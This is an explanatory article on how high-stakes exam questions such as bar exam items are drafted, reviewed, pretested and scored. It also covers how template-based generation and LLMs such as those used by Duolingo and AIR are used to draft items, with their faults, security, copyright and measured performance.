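# Automated support for writing and reviewing high-stakes exam questions: benefits and risks

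## How high-stakes exam questions are written, reviewed and tried out

High-stakes exams are tests whose results decide something important and hard to undo, such as whether someone gets a licence to practise law or medicine, a university place or a school-leaving qualification. Experts in the tested field write the questions, other experts review them, and many exam bodies try the questions out on real candidates before any answer counts. Researchers have worked for decades on automating parts of this process. Since about 2022, large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can write and judge text on request, have made it possible to automate far more of it, from drafting questions to checking them for bias. How much an exam body can safely automate depends on which problems the human process catches at each step.

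A licensing exam can fail a competent person, who may have spent years and a great deal of money preparing, or pass someone who will harm clients or patients. *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (California State Auditor, 2026) describes the bar exam, which would-be lawyers must pass, as a way of telling the minimally competent apart from people whose work could hurt the public.

The US National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit, has published unusually detailed accounts of how it makes questions for the bar exam. Its Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) has 200 multiple-choice questions on seven subjects, and 54 US jurisdictions were using it in 2019. A successor, the NextGen exam, was ready to launch by May 2026. The accounts come from NCBE's own staff and volunteers. The Auditor, who audited the State Bar of California, used NCBE's procedures as a standard for comparison but did not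 test them, so the evidence describes the process as NCBE designed it.

Faulty questions make scores less precise, which does the most harm near the pass mark. NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) gives a standard error of measurement of about 11.5 points on a scale from 500 to 750. This is the typical amount a person's score varies through imprecision alone. NCBE recommends a pass mark between 610 and 620. A candidate whose true level is 615 would score between about 603 and 627 on roughly two sittings in three, and so could pass or fail by luck.

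### What a score is supposed to mean

The field's common reference is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publishes jointly with two other American bodies, the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The 2014 edition still governs because the revision now under way has not been published. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) names the people responsible for the revision, and NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a session on the new foundations chapters for April 10, 2026. In a companion session, AERA and NCME presented proposed changes to the chapters on test development, administration and scoring, and invited members to object.

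Its opening chapter, *Validity*, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. An exam therefore cannot be called valid in general, and each use of its scores needs its own support. For example, a mathematics score may be good evidence that a pupil has mastered the curriculum but poor evidence about the pupil's teacher. The amount of support needed may depend on the stakes.

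The knowledge or skill that an exam is meant to measure is its construct. For the NextGen exam, the construct is roughly the ability to apply basic legal principles through the core skills of a lawyer in the first three years of practice. One classic problem is construct underrepresentation, where an exam measures too little of its construct. Examples are a reading test with only one kind of passage and a bar exam with no writing. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores depend on something outside the construct. A mathematics test full of long word problems, for example, partly measures reading, which puts pupils who are still learning the language at a disadvantage.

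Fixing one fault can introduce the other. NCBE gives 30 percent of the NextGen score to performance tasks, in which candidates work through a file of documents and write something a lawyer might write, because multiple-choice questions alone would miss that skill. But in an October 2024 trial, one candidate in ten took nearly 74 minutes or longer on some tasks that the designers had expected to take 60. A task that rewards speed is itself flawed if speed is not part of what the exam is meant to measure. NCBE adjusted its timing guidance after the trial.

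### From content outline to approved draft

In testing, an item is one question together with its answer options, the correct answer, and any passage or picture it depends on. *MBE Test Development* (Hill, 2015) includes several items. In one, a woman from State A sues a retailer in a State B court over undelivered goods worth $100,000. The retailer has its main place of business in State B but is incorporated in State C. Twenty days after receiving the court papers, it files to move the case to a federal court. The candidate must decide whether that was proper.

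The correct option, or key, is that the removal was not proper, because the retailer is a citizen of State B. American law generally lets a defendant move a case to federal court when the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, but a defendant sued in its home state cannot move the case for that reason. The three wrong options, or distractors, are meant to attract people who do not know the answer. One is that the removal was proper because the parties are from different states and the sum is large enough. A candidate who has learned the general rule but not the exception will pick it. Another is that the retailer filed too late, which will tempt someone unsure of the thirty-day limit.

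Work on a high-stakes exam question begins well before anyone writes it. For the NextGen bar exam, NCBE surveyed the profession on which tasks new lawyers perform, how often they perform them, and how much harm mistakes cause. Expert panels used the answers to write a blueprint that sets the exam's topics and their weights. The blueprint is the main safeguard against leaving out things the exam should measure, since without it drafters would tend to write about whatever makes a neat question.

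Each drafter then receives part of the outline. Committee members work alone at this stage, drawing on cases, treatises and their own practice. Timothy Davis, a law professor who had chaired the contracts committee since 2008, calls thinking up the scenario the hardest part of the process in *How Are Questions Written for NCBE's Exams?* (2019), an article in NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner. Under NCBE's guidelines, drafters should use the fewest people and facts that will support the key and keep the distractors plausible, and should test core concepts rather than obscure ones. Every detail in the removal item is needed, since there would be no fourth option without State C and no question of lateness without the twenty days. The drafter also cites the rule or case behind the key.

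An NCBE editor, who is always a lawyer, checks the draft next. The editor looks for unclear facts, confirms that the key and citation are correct, and makes sure that no distractor is also a defensible answer. Authors can easily write such a distractor without noticing, because they already know which answer is meant to be correct.

Two outsiders who did not help draft the item then review it. The Auditor reports that NCBE uses two independent experts for each subject, 14 in all. Hill and Davis both describe the pair as a practising lawyer and a law professor with expertise in the subject. Kane and Southwick (2019), two NCBE staff members, say that the professor teaches the subject but the practitioner or judge may have no special knowledge of it. The difference matters because a specialist is more likely to notice that a court has changed the rule, while a generalist is better placed to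 notice that the item is too refined for someone just entering the profession.

The full drafting committee meets twice a year and considers the points that the editor and outside reviewers have raised about each item. Members rewrite the item together, assign someone to revise it, or retire it. Items the committee approves are ready for candidates to try.

Reviewers look for bias throughout. Kane and Southwick give the example of a contract for chandeliers. Candidates don't need to know what a chandelier is to apply contract law, but those who don't know the word may lose time or confidence over it, and candidates from higher-income families are more likely to know it. Wellington (2023), in *The Next Generation of the Bar Exam*, uses a food-poisoning case in which somebody buys a "hoagie", a word for a sandwich in only some parts of the United States. If a candidate from elsewhere answers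 incorrectly, the examiner cannot tell whether they misunderstood product liability or just didn't know the word.

The same item also has to work in several accessible formats. NCBE produced Braille, large-print and audio versions of the paper MBE, and the NextGen software has text-to-speech, adjustable contrast and resizable text. An item that depends on a diagram or page layout may become harder or impossible to answer in one of these formats for reasons unrelated to law.

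### Pretesting and what the numbers mean

Even careful reviewers can only guess how candidates will respond to a question, so NCBE pretests every multiple-choice question by including it in a live exam without counting it toward the score. Of the 200 questions on an MBE, 175 count and 25 are being pretested. Candidates cannot tell which are which, so they try equally hard on both. Because different versions of the booklet contain different trial questions, NCBE could try out 100 at one sitting in 2015, when each booklet had room for only ten.

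The simplest statistic is facility, the proportion of candidates who answer correctly. American sources often call it the p-value, which is unrelated to the p-value in significance testing. Discrimination is how well the item separates stronger candidates from weaker ones, and a common measure is the correlation between answering the item correctly and total exam score.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 candidates meet the removal item. The key attracts 620 of them, the "different states" distractor 240, and the other two 100 and 40. The facility is 0.62. Suppose also that those who chose the key average 128 correct answers on the 175 scored questions, that the rest average 118, and that the standard deviation of all the scores is 19. The correlation is then

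r = ((128 − 118) / 19) × √(0.62 × 0.38) ≈ 0.26.

Such a low correlation is ordinary. In NCBE's January 2026 trial of the NextGen exam, which about 1,500 people completed, single-answer multiple-choice questions had a mean facility of 0.60 and a mean correlation of 0.24. One right-or-wrong answer gives little information about a person, so exams need many questions.

A correlation near zero means that strong and weak candidates do about equally well on the item. A negative correlation means that stronger candidates are less likely than weaker ones to choose the keyed answer, often because the key is wrong or a distractor is also correct. Distractors are checked separately. The psychometric firm that analysed California's February 2025 exam, for example, wanted at least three of the four options to draw at least 5 percent of candidates each. The removal item would pass, though a committee might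 replace the option that only 40 people chose.

Facility has a defect, which is that it depends on who sat the exam. The same item looks harder in a weak year. Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by modelling the chance of a correct answer from the person's ability, θ, and the item's own properties. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which NCBE uses:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

Here b is the item's difficulty, measured in logits on the same scale as ability. A person whose ability equals b has an even chance of answering correctly. If all 1,000 candidates in the example had ability 0, a facility of 0.62 would give a b of ln(0.38/0.62), or about −0.5. Real candidates differ in ability, which moves the estimate slightly further from zero. Estimating these values from responses is called calibration. When the Rasch model fits the data, b should be about the same whichever group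 takes the item, which lets an exam body compare one year's paper with another's.

The Rasch model treats all items as equally discriminating. The two-parameter model drops that assumption and adds a discrimination value, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

For an item with b = −0.5, the chance of a correct answer at three levels of ability is as follows.

| Ability (θ) | a = 0.3 | a = 1 (same as Rasch) | a = 2 |
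|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

When a is 0.3, a strong candidate is only modestly more likely to answer correctly than a weak one. An item gives a²P(1 − P) of statistical information about a person, so when P is one half, an item with a = 1 gives about as much information as eleven items with a = 0.3. Very easy items are of little use because they give little information. With a = 1, an item that a candidate has a 95 percent chance of answering correctly gives about a fifth as much as one at 50 percent. This is why most NextGen items have facilities between 0.30 and 0.90.

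Estimating the extra parameter, a, reliably takes more responses than estimating b alone. Even the Rasch model requires a fair number of responses. In the January 2026 trial, NCBE considered the 1,038 people who completed its main form enough for stable calibration. It used the two other forms, with about 230 people each, mainly for pretesting and more limited analysis.

Pretest data also allow a statistical check for differential item functioning (DIF), a sign of bias in which people of equal ability from different groups perform differently on an item. A lower average for one group does not show that an item is unfair, as Wellington points out, since the groups may differ in what they know. NCBE found isolated cases of DIF in its October 2024 trial and sent those items back for review.

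None of these statistics can establish that an item is legally correct. If every law school still teaches a rule that a court overturned last month, an item based on the old rule will separate strong students from weak ones well.

### Assembly, scoring and removal

An item with acceptable statistics joins a pool, from which NCBE's editors and committee chairs build an exam that matches the content outline and is about as difficult as earlier exams. Some faults appear only when items are combined. A candidate who meets three excellent items about car crashes may confuse their facts, so staff limit such repeats and space out those that remain. Kane and Southwick compare assembling the exam to solving a sudoku. Software does much of the arranging, but people decide which scenarios are too alike. The drafting committee then reviews the proposed set at two successive meetings, mainly to confirm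 that each key still reflects current law.

Some scored questions are "equators", which NCBE has used before. Because their difficulty is known, NCBE can use them to tell whether a change in scores comes from the candidates or from the new questions, and it adjusts the final scores accordingly. A leaked equator would distort that adjustment for everyone, including candidates who never saw the leak.

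After the exam but before scores are released, staff run the statistics again on every scored question. If a question proves extremely difficult, or if candidates have complained about it, committee members discuss it by teleconference. They look for errors and misleading wording, and confirm that the scoring system has the right answer key. If they find a fault, the exam body can correct the key or leave the question out of the score, as the California bar did with 29 of its 200 questions in February 2025. Removing a question protects candidates from an unfair mark, but it doesn't restore the time they spent on it, and it reduces the exam's coverage of the topic it tested.

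### Why exam bodies want more items than they can easily write

NCBE may take up to three years to develop one multiple-choice question. Much of that time is spent waiting, because committees meet every six months and new questions have to be tried out in live exams, which were held only in February and July. In 2015 NCBE was preparing its February papers for the printer about nine months ahead and its July papers about twenty months ahead, partly to have a spare exam ready if one leaked. The work also takes considerable expert time. In 2019 the seven MBE committees had 44 members, all judges, practising lawyers or law teachers, and editors, outside reviewers and psychometric staff worked on the questions too.

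Such a system can supply two exam papers a year, but many exam bodies now want to test more often. Every extra sitting gives candidates another chance to remember questions and pass them on. In *Using Artificial Intelligence in Test Construction*, Suárez-Álvarez, He and colleagues (2026) say that one of the main difficulties of writing items by hand is the need for parallel versions, because questions can become public online. They add that experienced subject experts are expensive and, in a new field, hard to find.

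Adaptive testing further increases the demand for questions. The computer chooses each question based on the candidate's performance so far, so the test can be shorter because candidates see few questions that are far too easy or too hard for them. But this requires a good supply of calibrated items at every level of difficulty. If no item should reach more than a fifth of the candidates, a 60-question adaptive exam needs at least 60 / 0.2 = 300 items. In practice it needs more, because the selection rule repeatedly picks the most informative ones. Even moving an exam from paper to computer can strain the supply. When NCBE put its 60-question ethics exam on computers in 2019, it had to recruit and train additional experts to enlarge the question bank.

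School systems face the same pressure. Lorié and Dadey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, a guide for American state education agencies, say that statewide tests depend on a continuous supply of new questions and passages, and that generative AI meets that need. Exam developers now use software for four kinds of task. It drafts new items or raw material for them. It checks items for wrong keys, second correct answers and poor wording, as NCBE's editors and outside reviewers do. It predicts an item's difficulty, measured as facility or b, before any candidate has seen it, which developers hope will reduce or remove the need for pretest responses. It also screens for bias, such as references to hoagies or chandeliers that could disadvantage some candidates. Lorié and Dadey judge that, for predicting difficulty and spotting bias, AI can add to data from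 real students but cannot yet replace it.

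## Drafting questions by machine

Exam developers draft questions by machine in two ways. In template-based generation, an expert writes a question with gaps, and a program fills them by rule. In the other method, the developer gives an LLM instructions and examples, and the LLM writes new text. Template-based generation is decades older, and exam bodies still use it. *Trust as a Product Feature* (Jackson, 2026) reports that close to 80 percent of questions and reading passages at ETS, the American non-profit that makes the TOEFL English test, now start as AI drafts. Jackson, who heads AI products at ETS, does not give the share of drafts that survive review.

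### Filling in a template

*Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items* (Gierl and Lai, 2013) uses a question that surgeons wrote for a medical licensing exam to show how templates work. A 24-year-old man has a firm, tender lump in his left groin that appeared suddenly two hours ago while he was lifting a piano. The candidate must choose the best next step from immediate hernia repair, drawing off fluid with a needle, ice packs, and "reduction" (pushing the lump back in).

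To turn this into a template, an expert decides which details can change. The hernia template has seven slots: the patient's age and sex, the pain, the place, the time of onset, the findings on examination and the white blood cell count.

The expert also has to judge how each change affects the question. In *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering*, Gierl, Zhou and Alves call the features that alter difficulty "radicals" and the surface features that don't "incidentals". *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* gives the example of a test in which people memorise lists of numbers. The number of digits is a radical, because three-digit numbers are harder to remember than two-digit ones. The particular numbers are incidentals, provided the writer excludes memorable ones such as 222.

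In the removal item from the previous section, the kind of goods would be an incidental, and so would the exact sum as long as it stayed above $75,000. Moving the retailer's main place of business out of State B, however, would change the key. An expert who wants interchangeable questions varies only the incidentals, and one who wants a range of difficulty varies radicals too. These labels start out as guesses. Sommer and Arendasy (2025) point out in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* that even experienced experts don't always know what makes a question hard, so the developer needs candidates' answers to confirm the labels.

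Next, the expert lists what may go in each slot and which entries belong together. For the hernia template, two practising physicians with long experience writing exam questions explained what a doctor needs to know to solve an existing question. They distinguished four kinds of hernia, each with its own pattern of signs.

| Kind of hernia | Pain | Onset | Examination | White cell count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
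| Trapped, no symptoms | none | a few months ago | protruding, painless | normal |
| Trapped, painful | intense | a few hours ago | tender | normal |
| Strangulated (blood supply cut off) | severe | a few days ago | tender and red | raised |
| Reducible (can be pushed back) | mild | a few days ago, after moving a piano | tender, reducible | normal |

These patterns constrain the program that fills the slots. The template allows eight ages (25 to 60 in steps of five), two sexes and four places on the body. If every slot varied freely, there would be 8 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 8,192 different questions, many of which would make no medical sense, such as one describing an intensely painful lump that is painless on examination. If the four clinical slots change together, as in the table, 8 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 256 questions remain, the number Gierl and Lai's software produced. The right treatment depends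 on the kind of hernia, so the key has to change with the row.

The great strength of this method is that the content is traceable, because an expert has chosen every phrase and knows why the key is correct in each version. If medical advice on strangulated hernias changes, the exam body can find every affected question and correct them all in one place. Templates can also produce questions in other languages. Gierl and Lai (2015), in *A Methodology for Multilingual Automatic Item Generation*, produced 360 medical questions in English and 360 in French. Sommer and Arendasy list Canada's medical licensing exam and ETS's admissions tests among the method's high-stakes uses.

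The main weakness is that the questions are too alike. Test developers call them "clones" or "Franken-items". The 256 hernia questions cover only four clinical situations, so an exam that included several of them would measure the same knowledge repeatedly. If the slots vary together, as in the table, the piano appears only with the reducible hernia. A candidate who had practised on a few of these questions could learn that a piano means the hernia is reducible, without learning anything about hernias.

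Clones are also weak protection against leaks. Sommer and Arendasy report that people who retake an identical ability test gain about 0.4 standard deviations on average, compared with about 0.22 if they get a different form. But when the new questions differ from the old ones only in surface features, the gain is often almost as large as with identical questions. If someone steals the template, every question made from it is compromised.

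Gierl and Lai address the problem of clones with a layered template, in which whole sentences are also slots. It raised the output to 16,384 questions, but most of the extra ones reword the same cases, and the wording slots can introduce new errors. One of the three closing questions in their published template asks for "the best prognosis", although all four options are treatments. One of the opening sentences says the patient was admitted "with pain", which contradicts the first row of the table. Unless somebody adds a constraint, the prognosis error alone would spoil thousands of questions.

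Savings are therefore hard to judge from the number of questions produced. Gierl and Lai cite an estimate of $1,500 to $2,500 for developing one question by hand. At that rate, the simple hernia template would have produced at least $384,000 worth of questions, but they cover only four clinical situations, and no exam body would pay that much for them. Building templates also requires skilled experts and programming, and templates based only on expert judgement often need substantial revision after review and pretesting. In most of the applications Sommer and Arendasy reviewed, developers still discarded 10 to 30 percent of the generated questions at calibration.

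### Drafting with a language model

Templates suit subjects in which an expert can write down the rules. They are little help with reading comprehension, because even a stock question such as "What is the main idea of the passage?" needs a new correct answer and new distractors for every passage. Attali and colleagues (2022) therefore tried a language model instead, in *The interactive reading task*.

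An LLM writes by repeatedly picking the next token (a word or part of a word) according to probabilities that depend on all the text so far. The developer steers the draft mainly through the prompt, the text that comes first. In template-based generation, an expert approves the content before the software produces anything. With an LLM, the expert can specify what is wanted but has to read the draft to find out what the model has written.

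The prompt usually begins with a specification. In *Using Generative AI for Item Development*, Cheban-Gore, Belwalkar and Curnow describe what the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a non-profit research organisation, had learned by April 2025 from having ChatGPT-4 write 45 items for each of three constructs. They advise developers to study the construct first, because items based on a poor understanding of it may end up measuring only part of it. The prompt, they say, should then define the construct and give the type of item, the desired difficulty, the purpose of the test and the people who will take it. They also recommend adding item-writing rules and good examples from a trusted source, then reading the results and revising the prompt, as AIR did in two rounds.

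The instructions they describe are for rating-scale items, in which people say how far they agree with a statement. These items have no key or distractors. An exam developer needs to specify more, including the rule or fact that makes the key correct and the mistake that each distractor should attract.

The developer can also give the model source material, which is a firmer basis than what it learned in training. *An LLM-Based Pipeline for Automatic Generation of LEET Language Comprehension Passages* (2026), a master's thesis from Sogang University in South Korea, does this for the reading section of the country's law school entrance test. Its system uses several LLM "agents" to search for documents on a topic, analyze how arguments unfold in past exam passages, plan a new passage of similar difficulty and write it. The system then follows a "hardening playbook" to write questions that set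 concepts against one another and include tempting distractors. Finally, it revises both the passage and the questions.

Another LLM graded the results. It rated the new material at least as high as real past papers on the density of concepts and the tension between ideas, although the passages were still more mechanically tidy than human-written ones. Such grades can help a developer compare two versions of a pipeline, but they are poor evidence that the questions would work in an exam, because a grading model may miss a shortcut that candidates would find or accept an answer key that an expert would dispute.

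A person can also do the critique. *AI-Assisted Exam Variant Generation* (Burke, 2025) describes an instructor who combined the two methods to make parallel exams for two university business courses. The instructor fixed the radicals, such as the date ranges and numerical cut-offs in data problems, and let ChatGPT vary the rest. The instructor then read each draft and either accepted it or asked for changes. This requires no programming, so ordinary teachers can do it. But the main safeguard was the instructor's understanding, whereas the NCBE process has an editor, two outside reviewers and a committee.

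### How Duolingo makes reading and listening questions

The Duolingo English Test, which more than 5,900 academic programmes accept as proof of English proficiency, is one of the best-documented examples of LLM drafting in a high-stakes exam. The test is adaptive and available online at any hour, so it needs a very large supply of questions. Duolingo's own staff wrote the accounts of how it works.

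In the Interactive Reading task, a candidate fills in missing words in the first half of a passage and then chooses a missing sentence. With the whole text on screen, the candidate highlights the answers to two questions, picks out an idea from the passage and chooses the best title.

Attali and colleagues built the original pipeline with GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI. They gave the model brief instructions, three to five example passages and a topic, and had it write more than 14,000 passages. Software then removed passages that were too long or too short, repeated themselves or contained offensive words. It also removed any passage with a sentence to which the model assigned a very low probability, which often means that the sentence makes no sense in context.

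For the title question, GPT-3 wrote several possible titles, and the software chose one as the key, partly by how closely it matched the passage. To get distractors, the developers had GPT-3 write other passages from the same instructions and topic, and then titles for those. Because each distractor was written for a different text, it is less likely to be a second correct answer, but it also doesn't come from a misreading of the passage. In the removal item, each distractor reflects a particular mistake about the law. A candidate who has caught one distinctive detail of the passage may be able to rule out several titles without understanding the whole.

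People first saw the material at this stage. Eighteen reviewers, six of them Duolingo staff, checked 789 passages and their questions, and each passage received at least three content reviews and two fairness reviews. The reviewers could suggest small edits but discarded any passage that needed more than a few, which left 454 passages.

The Interactive Listening task gives experts more influence at the start. The candidate plays a student talking to a professor or another student, for example to ask for a letter of recommendation, and chooses the best reply to each line they hear. *A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task* (2024) describes how Duolingo first produced these conversations, again with GPT-3. Assessment experts chose 130 basic situations, and GPT-3 wrote 50 more detailed versions of each, or 6,500 in all. Software then removed near-duplicates, leaving only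 3,900. Further rewriting brought the total to almost 18,000, from which GPT-3 wrote nearly 125,000 conversations.

The key to each question is the line that the student originally spoke. For distractors, the software searched a bank of nearly a million lines from all the conversations, favouring lines from the same situation and from a similar point in the exchange. It then used a language model to judge how well each line would fit, by averaging the log probabilities of its n tokens:

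score = (1/n) × Σ log P(token | scenario, conversation so far, earlier tokens in the line).

In an invented example, the key scores −1.5 and three possible distractors score −1.3, −2.4 and −6.0. The first is more probable than the key, so it may be a second correct answer, and the software would drop it. The second is less likely than the key but still believable, which is about as likely as a distractor should be. The third is so unlikely that few candidates would choose it, so the software would rank it near the bottom. The software uses a similar calculation to check whether the next line of the conversation would still make sense after the distractor.

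The score measures how natural a reply sounds at that point, not whether it is correct. The filter may therefore remove some of the distractors that would most tempt a weak listener. It also can't guarantee that the remaining distractors are wrong, so people still had to check them.

For each question, reviewers chose the best four of about six distractors, edited them where necessary and wrote new ones if there were too few. They checked that the key was correct and the conversation was logical. They abandoned any task that would have taken more than 20 minutes to fix. Four senior reviewers then went over the edits, and three fairness reviewers judged each task.

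| | Interactive Reading (2022) | Interactive Listening (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts | over 14,000 passages | nearly 125,000 conversations |
| Sent to reviewers | 789 | 900 |
| Kept | 454 (58%) | 713 (79%) |
| Review time for each | about 15 minutes | about 1 hour |

Reviewers of the reading passages threw out work that the listening reviewers would have had time to repair, so the higher survival rate for listening does not show that the drafts were better. Producing another thousand conversations takes little human effort, but reviewing them at an hour each would take about 1,000 hours. Each listening task contains five or six questions, so review takes 10 to 12 minutes a question, which is still far less time than NCBE's process takes.

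Both papers describe pilots with models that are now several generations old. *Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025), the exam's technical manual, describes the procedure as of July 2025. Language-testing specialists design each type of task and try out different versions on volunteers. AI engineers write a separate prompt for each type and refine it to reduce the number of unusable drafts. The model can then produce hundreds or thousands of items quickly.

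Automatic filters then check for language errors, biased wording and banned terms, such as words for specific acts of violence. Subject experts read every item that gets through, edit it if necessary and check its facts. Two or three other reviewers judge whether each item is fair to people of different backgrounds, and staff edit or exclude any that these reviewers flag. Reviewers also receive training items among their normal work, which lets Duolingo monitor their consistency. The listening task has changed since 2024. Candidates now hear the opening situation instead of reading it, and answer three or four questions about it before the conversation starts.

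Experts thus decide what kind of question to ask and whether each draft is acceptable, while the model writes nearly all of the wording. This division of labour can also affect what the exam measures. In *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, Cushing (2025) argues that Duolingo's commitment to automated generation and scoring limits how fully its test can represent academic English. In Cushing's comparison, TOEFL has more extensive reading and listening passages and requires candidates to combine information from several texts. ETS published the study and makes TOEFL, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But Attali and colleagues' account gives the argument some support, since they required that software be able to generate and score the reading questions. An exam body that rules out every task a machine can't produce risks construct underrepresentation before anyone has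 drafted a question.

### What goes wrong in drafts

The most serious fault is a wrong key, or a distractor that is also correct. Several rounds of review don't remove every case. When people tried the 2022 reading questions, about 3 percent of the distractors attracted stronger test takers, on average, than the key did. In Burke's business exams, ChatGPT proposed numerical cut-offs that left no data to analyse, so the questions had no sensible answer. It also gave broad time spans where an exact date was necessary, so two students could have made different but defensible calculations. The instructor caught these faults before the exam, but they are easy to miss in a quick read because the wording is fluent and the problem appears only when someone works through the question.

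Distractors can also be too weak. Duolingo's software looked for distractors about as long as the key, so when the key was unusually short or long, it sometimes found fewer than the planned six. A bank of old lines will always contain something that fits the grammar, but a good distractor also has to appeal to someone who has misunderstood. In law or medicine, writing one requires knowing which mistakes students make. A developer with records of past wrong answers could include them in the prompt.

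A question may also look right but test the wrong thing. *Prompting Strategies for Language Model-Based Item Generation in K-12 Education* (2025) discusses a draft meant to test whether pupils understand the prefix "mis-". It used the words "match", "use" and "conduct", so a pupil who understood the prefix could fail for not knowing one of the words. In professional exams, the usual problem is a question that tests recall when the blueprint requires reasoning. The Korean thesis found that ordinary prompting produces fluent, factual text but falls short on difficult inference questions, so its pipeline plans the conflict between ideas before writing anything. Reviewers who check only that the key is correct will miss questions that test the wrong thing.

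LLMs also invent facts, because they generate probable text and a false statement can be as probable as a true one. This was one reason why Duolingo wrote its listening conversations in advance, when reviewers could check them, instead of having a model reply to each candidate live. An invented fact in an English test mostly distracts or confuses the candidate, but an invented exception to a rule in a law exam could make the answer key wrong.

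Repetition is harder to notice because each draft may be good by itself. In Duolingo's first set of listening scenarios, 25 academic subjects made up over 90 percent of those that mentioned a subject. The developers had already shuffled the examples in the prompt to encourage variety, with little effect. They then had GPT-3 rewrite the scenarios around neglected subjects from a list of common degrees, and the top 25 subjects made up only 31 percent of the new set. AIR also found redundant items despite a detailed prompt. A blueprint protects against this only if someone compares it with the whole batch, because a reviewer who sees one question at a time cannot tell how many others use the same subject.

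Most edits to the listening tasks dealt with content that broke the fairness guidelines, questions that required background knowledge, jargon or overly complex topics, and lapses in logic. AIR's team had followed good practice in its prompts and reviewed the content, yet when about 700 people tried the items, statistical analysis still flagged some of them. Cheban-Gore and colleagues concluded that AI should assist human developers, not replace them, and that developers should keep reviewing and testing what it produces.

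### Secrecy and ownership

An exam question is useful only while candidates haven't seen it, and drafting with an LLM often means sending it to another company's computers. In the 2024 listening pipeline, Duolingo's software sent the scenario, conversation, key and possible distractors to an OpenAI model to score them, so the outside service handled the questions with their answers. AIR recommends a secure platform restricted to the organisation's own staff and clear rules on how the test development team may use AI-generated items. AIR had no leaks in its pilot but left open how such systems retain and reuse material from earlier prompts. If a provider trained later models on exam drafts, a candidate asking a chatbot for practice questions might receive something close to a real one.

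Even if no questions leak, candidates can also practise on questions from the same kind of model. Duolingo encourages this by offering a free practice test, with items produced by the same methods as the official ones but drawn from a separate pool. In *Exploring AI-Enabled Test Practice, Affect, and Test Outcomes in Language Assessment*, Burstein, Cardwell and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of 25,969 people taking the official test for the first time. Those who had taken no practice test averaged 108.5 on a scale from 10 to 160. Those who had taken one to three averaged about 112, and those who had taken seven or more averaged 108.6.

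This pattern is reassuring for Duolingo because it suggests that candidates can't get a high score just by drilling. But candidates chose how much to practise, and weaker ones may have practised more because they were worried, which would hide any benefit. Sommer and Arendasy's review of ability tests found that practice raises scores by 0.22 to 0.40 standard deviations, and that the gain depends on how closely the practice questions resemble the real ones. A coaching company with a similar LLM could now make very close imitations, especially since Duolingo published its listening prompts in an appendix to the 2024 paper. An exam body can't prevent that, but it can offer free practice to everyone and check whether its questions have regular features, like the piano, that give the answer away.

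Exam bodies also depend on copyright to stop others from republishing their questions. US copyright law protects only work written by humans. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025, in the second part of its report on copyright and artificial intelligence, that with current technology, prompts alone don't give people enough control over the output to make them its authors. People can still have rights in text they wrote themselves, in creative changes they made to a machine's draft, and in a creative selection or arrangement of the material.

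An exam body probably has a strong claim to questions from a template, because an expert wrote the sentences. Its claim to an LLM draft that reviewers approved unchanged would be much weaker, although it might still have rights in the exam as a whole. Burke's instructor kept every prompt, output and edit to make the process transparent. This kind of record would also show which words a person wrote, which could matter in a dispute.

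Developers may also infringe copyright without knowing it. LLMs are trained on text that can include practice books and released exam papers, and they sometimes reproduce passages almost word for word. Copyright does not cover the legal rule or medical fact that a question tests, so anyone may write a question about the home-state exception. Copying another publisher's scenario and options is riskier, and it would also favour candidates who had studied the original. The reviews that Naismith and colleagues describe cover accuracy, language and fairness. Reviewers would notice a copied question only if they happened to recognise it, so a developer would also need software that compares each draft with published questions.

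## How machine-drafted questions perform with test takers

Most research on machine-drafted questions relies on experts' opinions of them. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review by Tan and colleagues of 60 papers on drafting with LLMs. Most of those papers never analysed how the questions worked with test takers. The exceptions that Isley and colleagues list are small. In a trial with 36 students of English language teaching, ChatGPT's questions discriminated between stronger and weaker students slightly less well than human-written ones. In another, with 207 people answering algebra questions, the LLM's questions discriminated slightly better.

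In most of the larger trials that followed, machine-drafted questions discriminated about as well on average as human-written ones, but they were often harder or easier than intended. A set of questions can also include many faulty ones even when its average discrimination is good.

### Questions used almost as the model wrote them

Isley and colleagues gave AI-drafted exams to 1,208 students in 71 classes at American colleges near the end of the spring 2025 semester. For each class, OpenAI's o3-mini received the syllabus and past homework or exams and wrote multiple-choice questions one at a time. The same model, prompted as a judge, labelled each question good or bad, and the software added some of the labelled questions to the prompt as examples. Once 20 questions were labelled good, the judge checked the answers, dropped any question whose answer key it judged incorrect, and kept the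 10 it rated hardest. No person edits or chooses questions in this procedure.

For comparison, another 478 students in 20 statistics classes took 10 questions from a 2012 practice paper for AP Statistics, an American exam that can earn high-school students college credit. The model picked these questions too, from a pool of 24, again favouring hard ones. Both groups had taken the same quantitative reasoning test at the start of the semester, so the researchers could put them on one scale of ability.

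Students answered about 60 percent of the AI questions correctly and 39 percent of the AP questions. The target in the prompt was a score of around 50 percent for an average student, so the AI exams were too easy by about as much as the AP questions were too hard. Average discrimination, which measures how well a question separates stronger students from weaker ones, was 1.3 for the AI questions and 1.2 for the AP questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, peaked at 0.79 for the AI exams and 0.72 for the AP ones.

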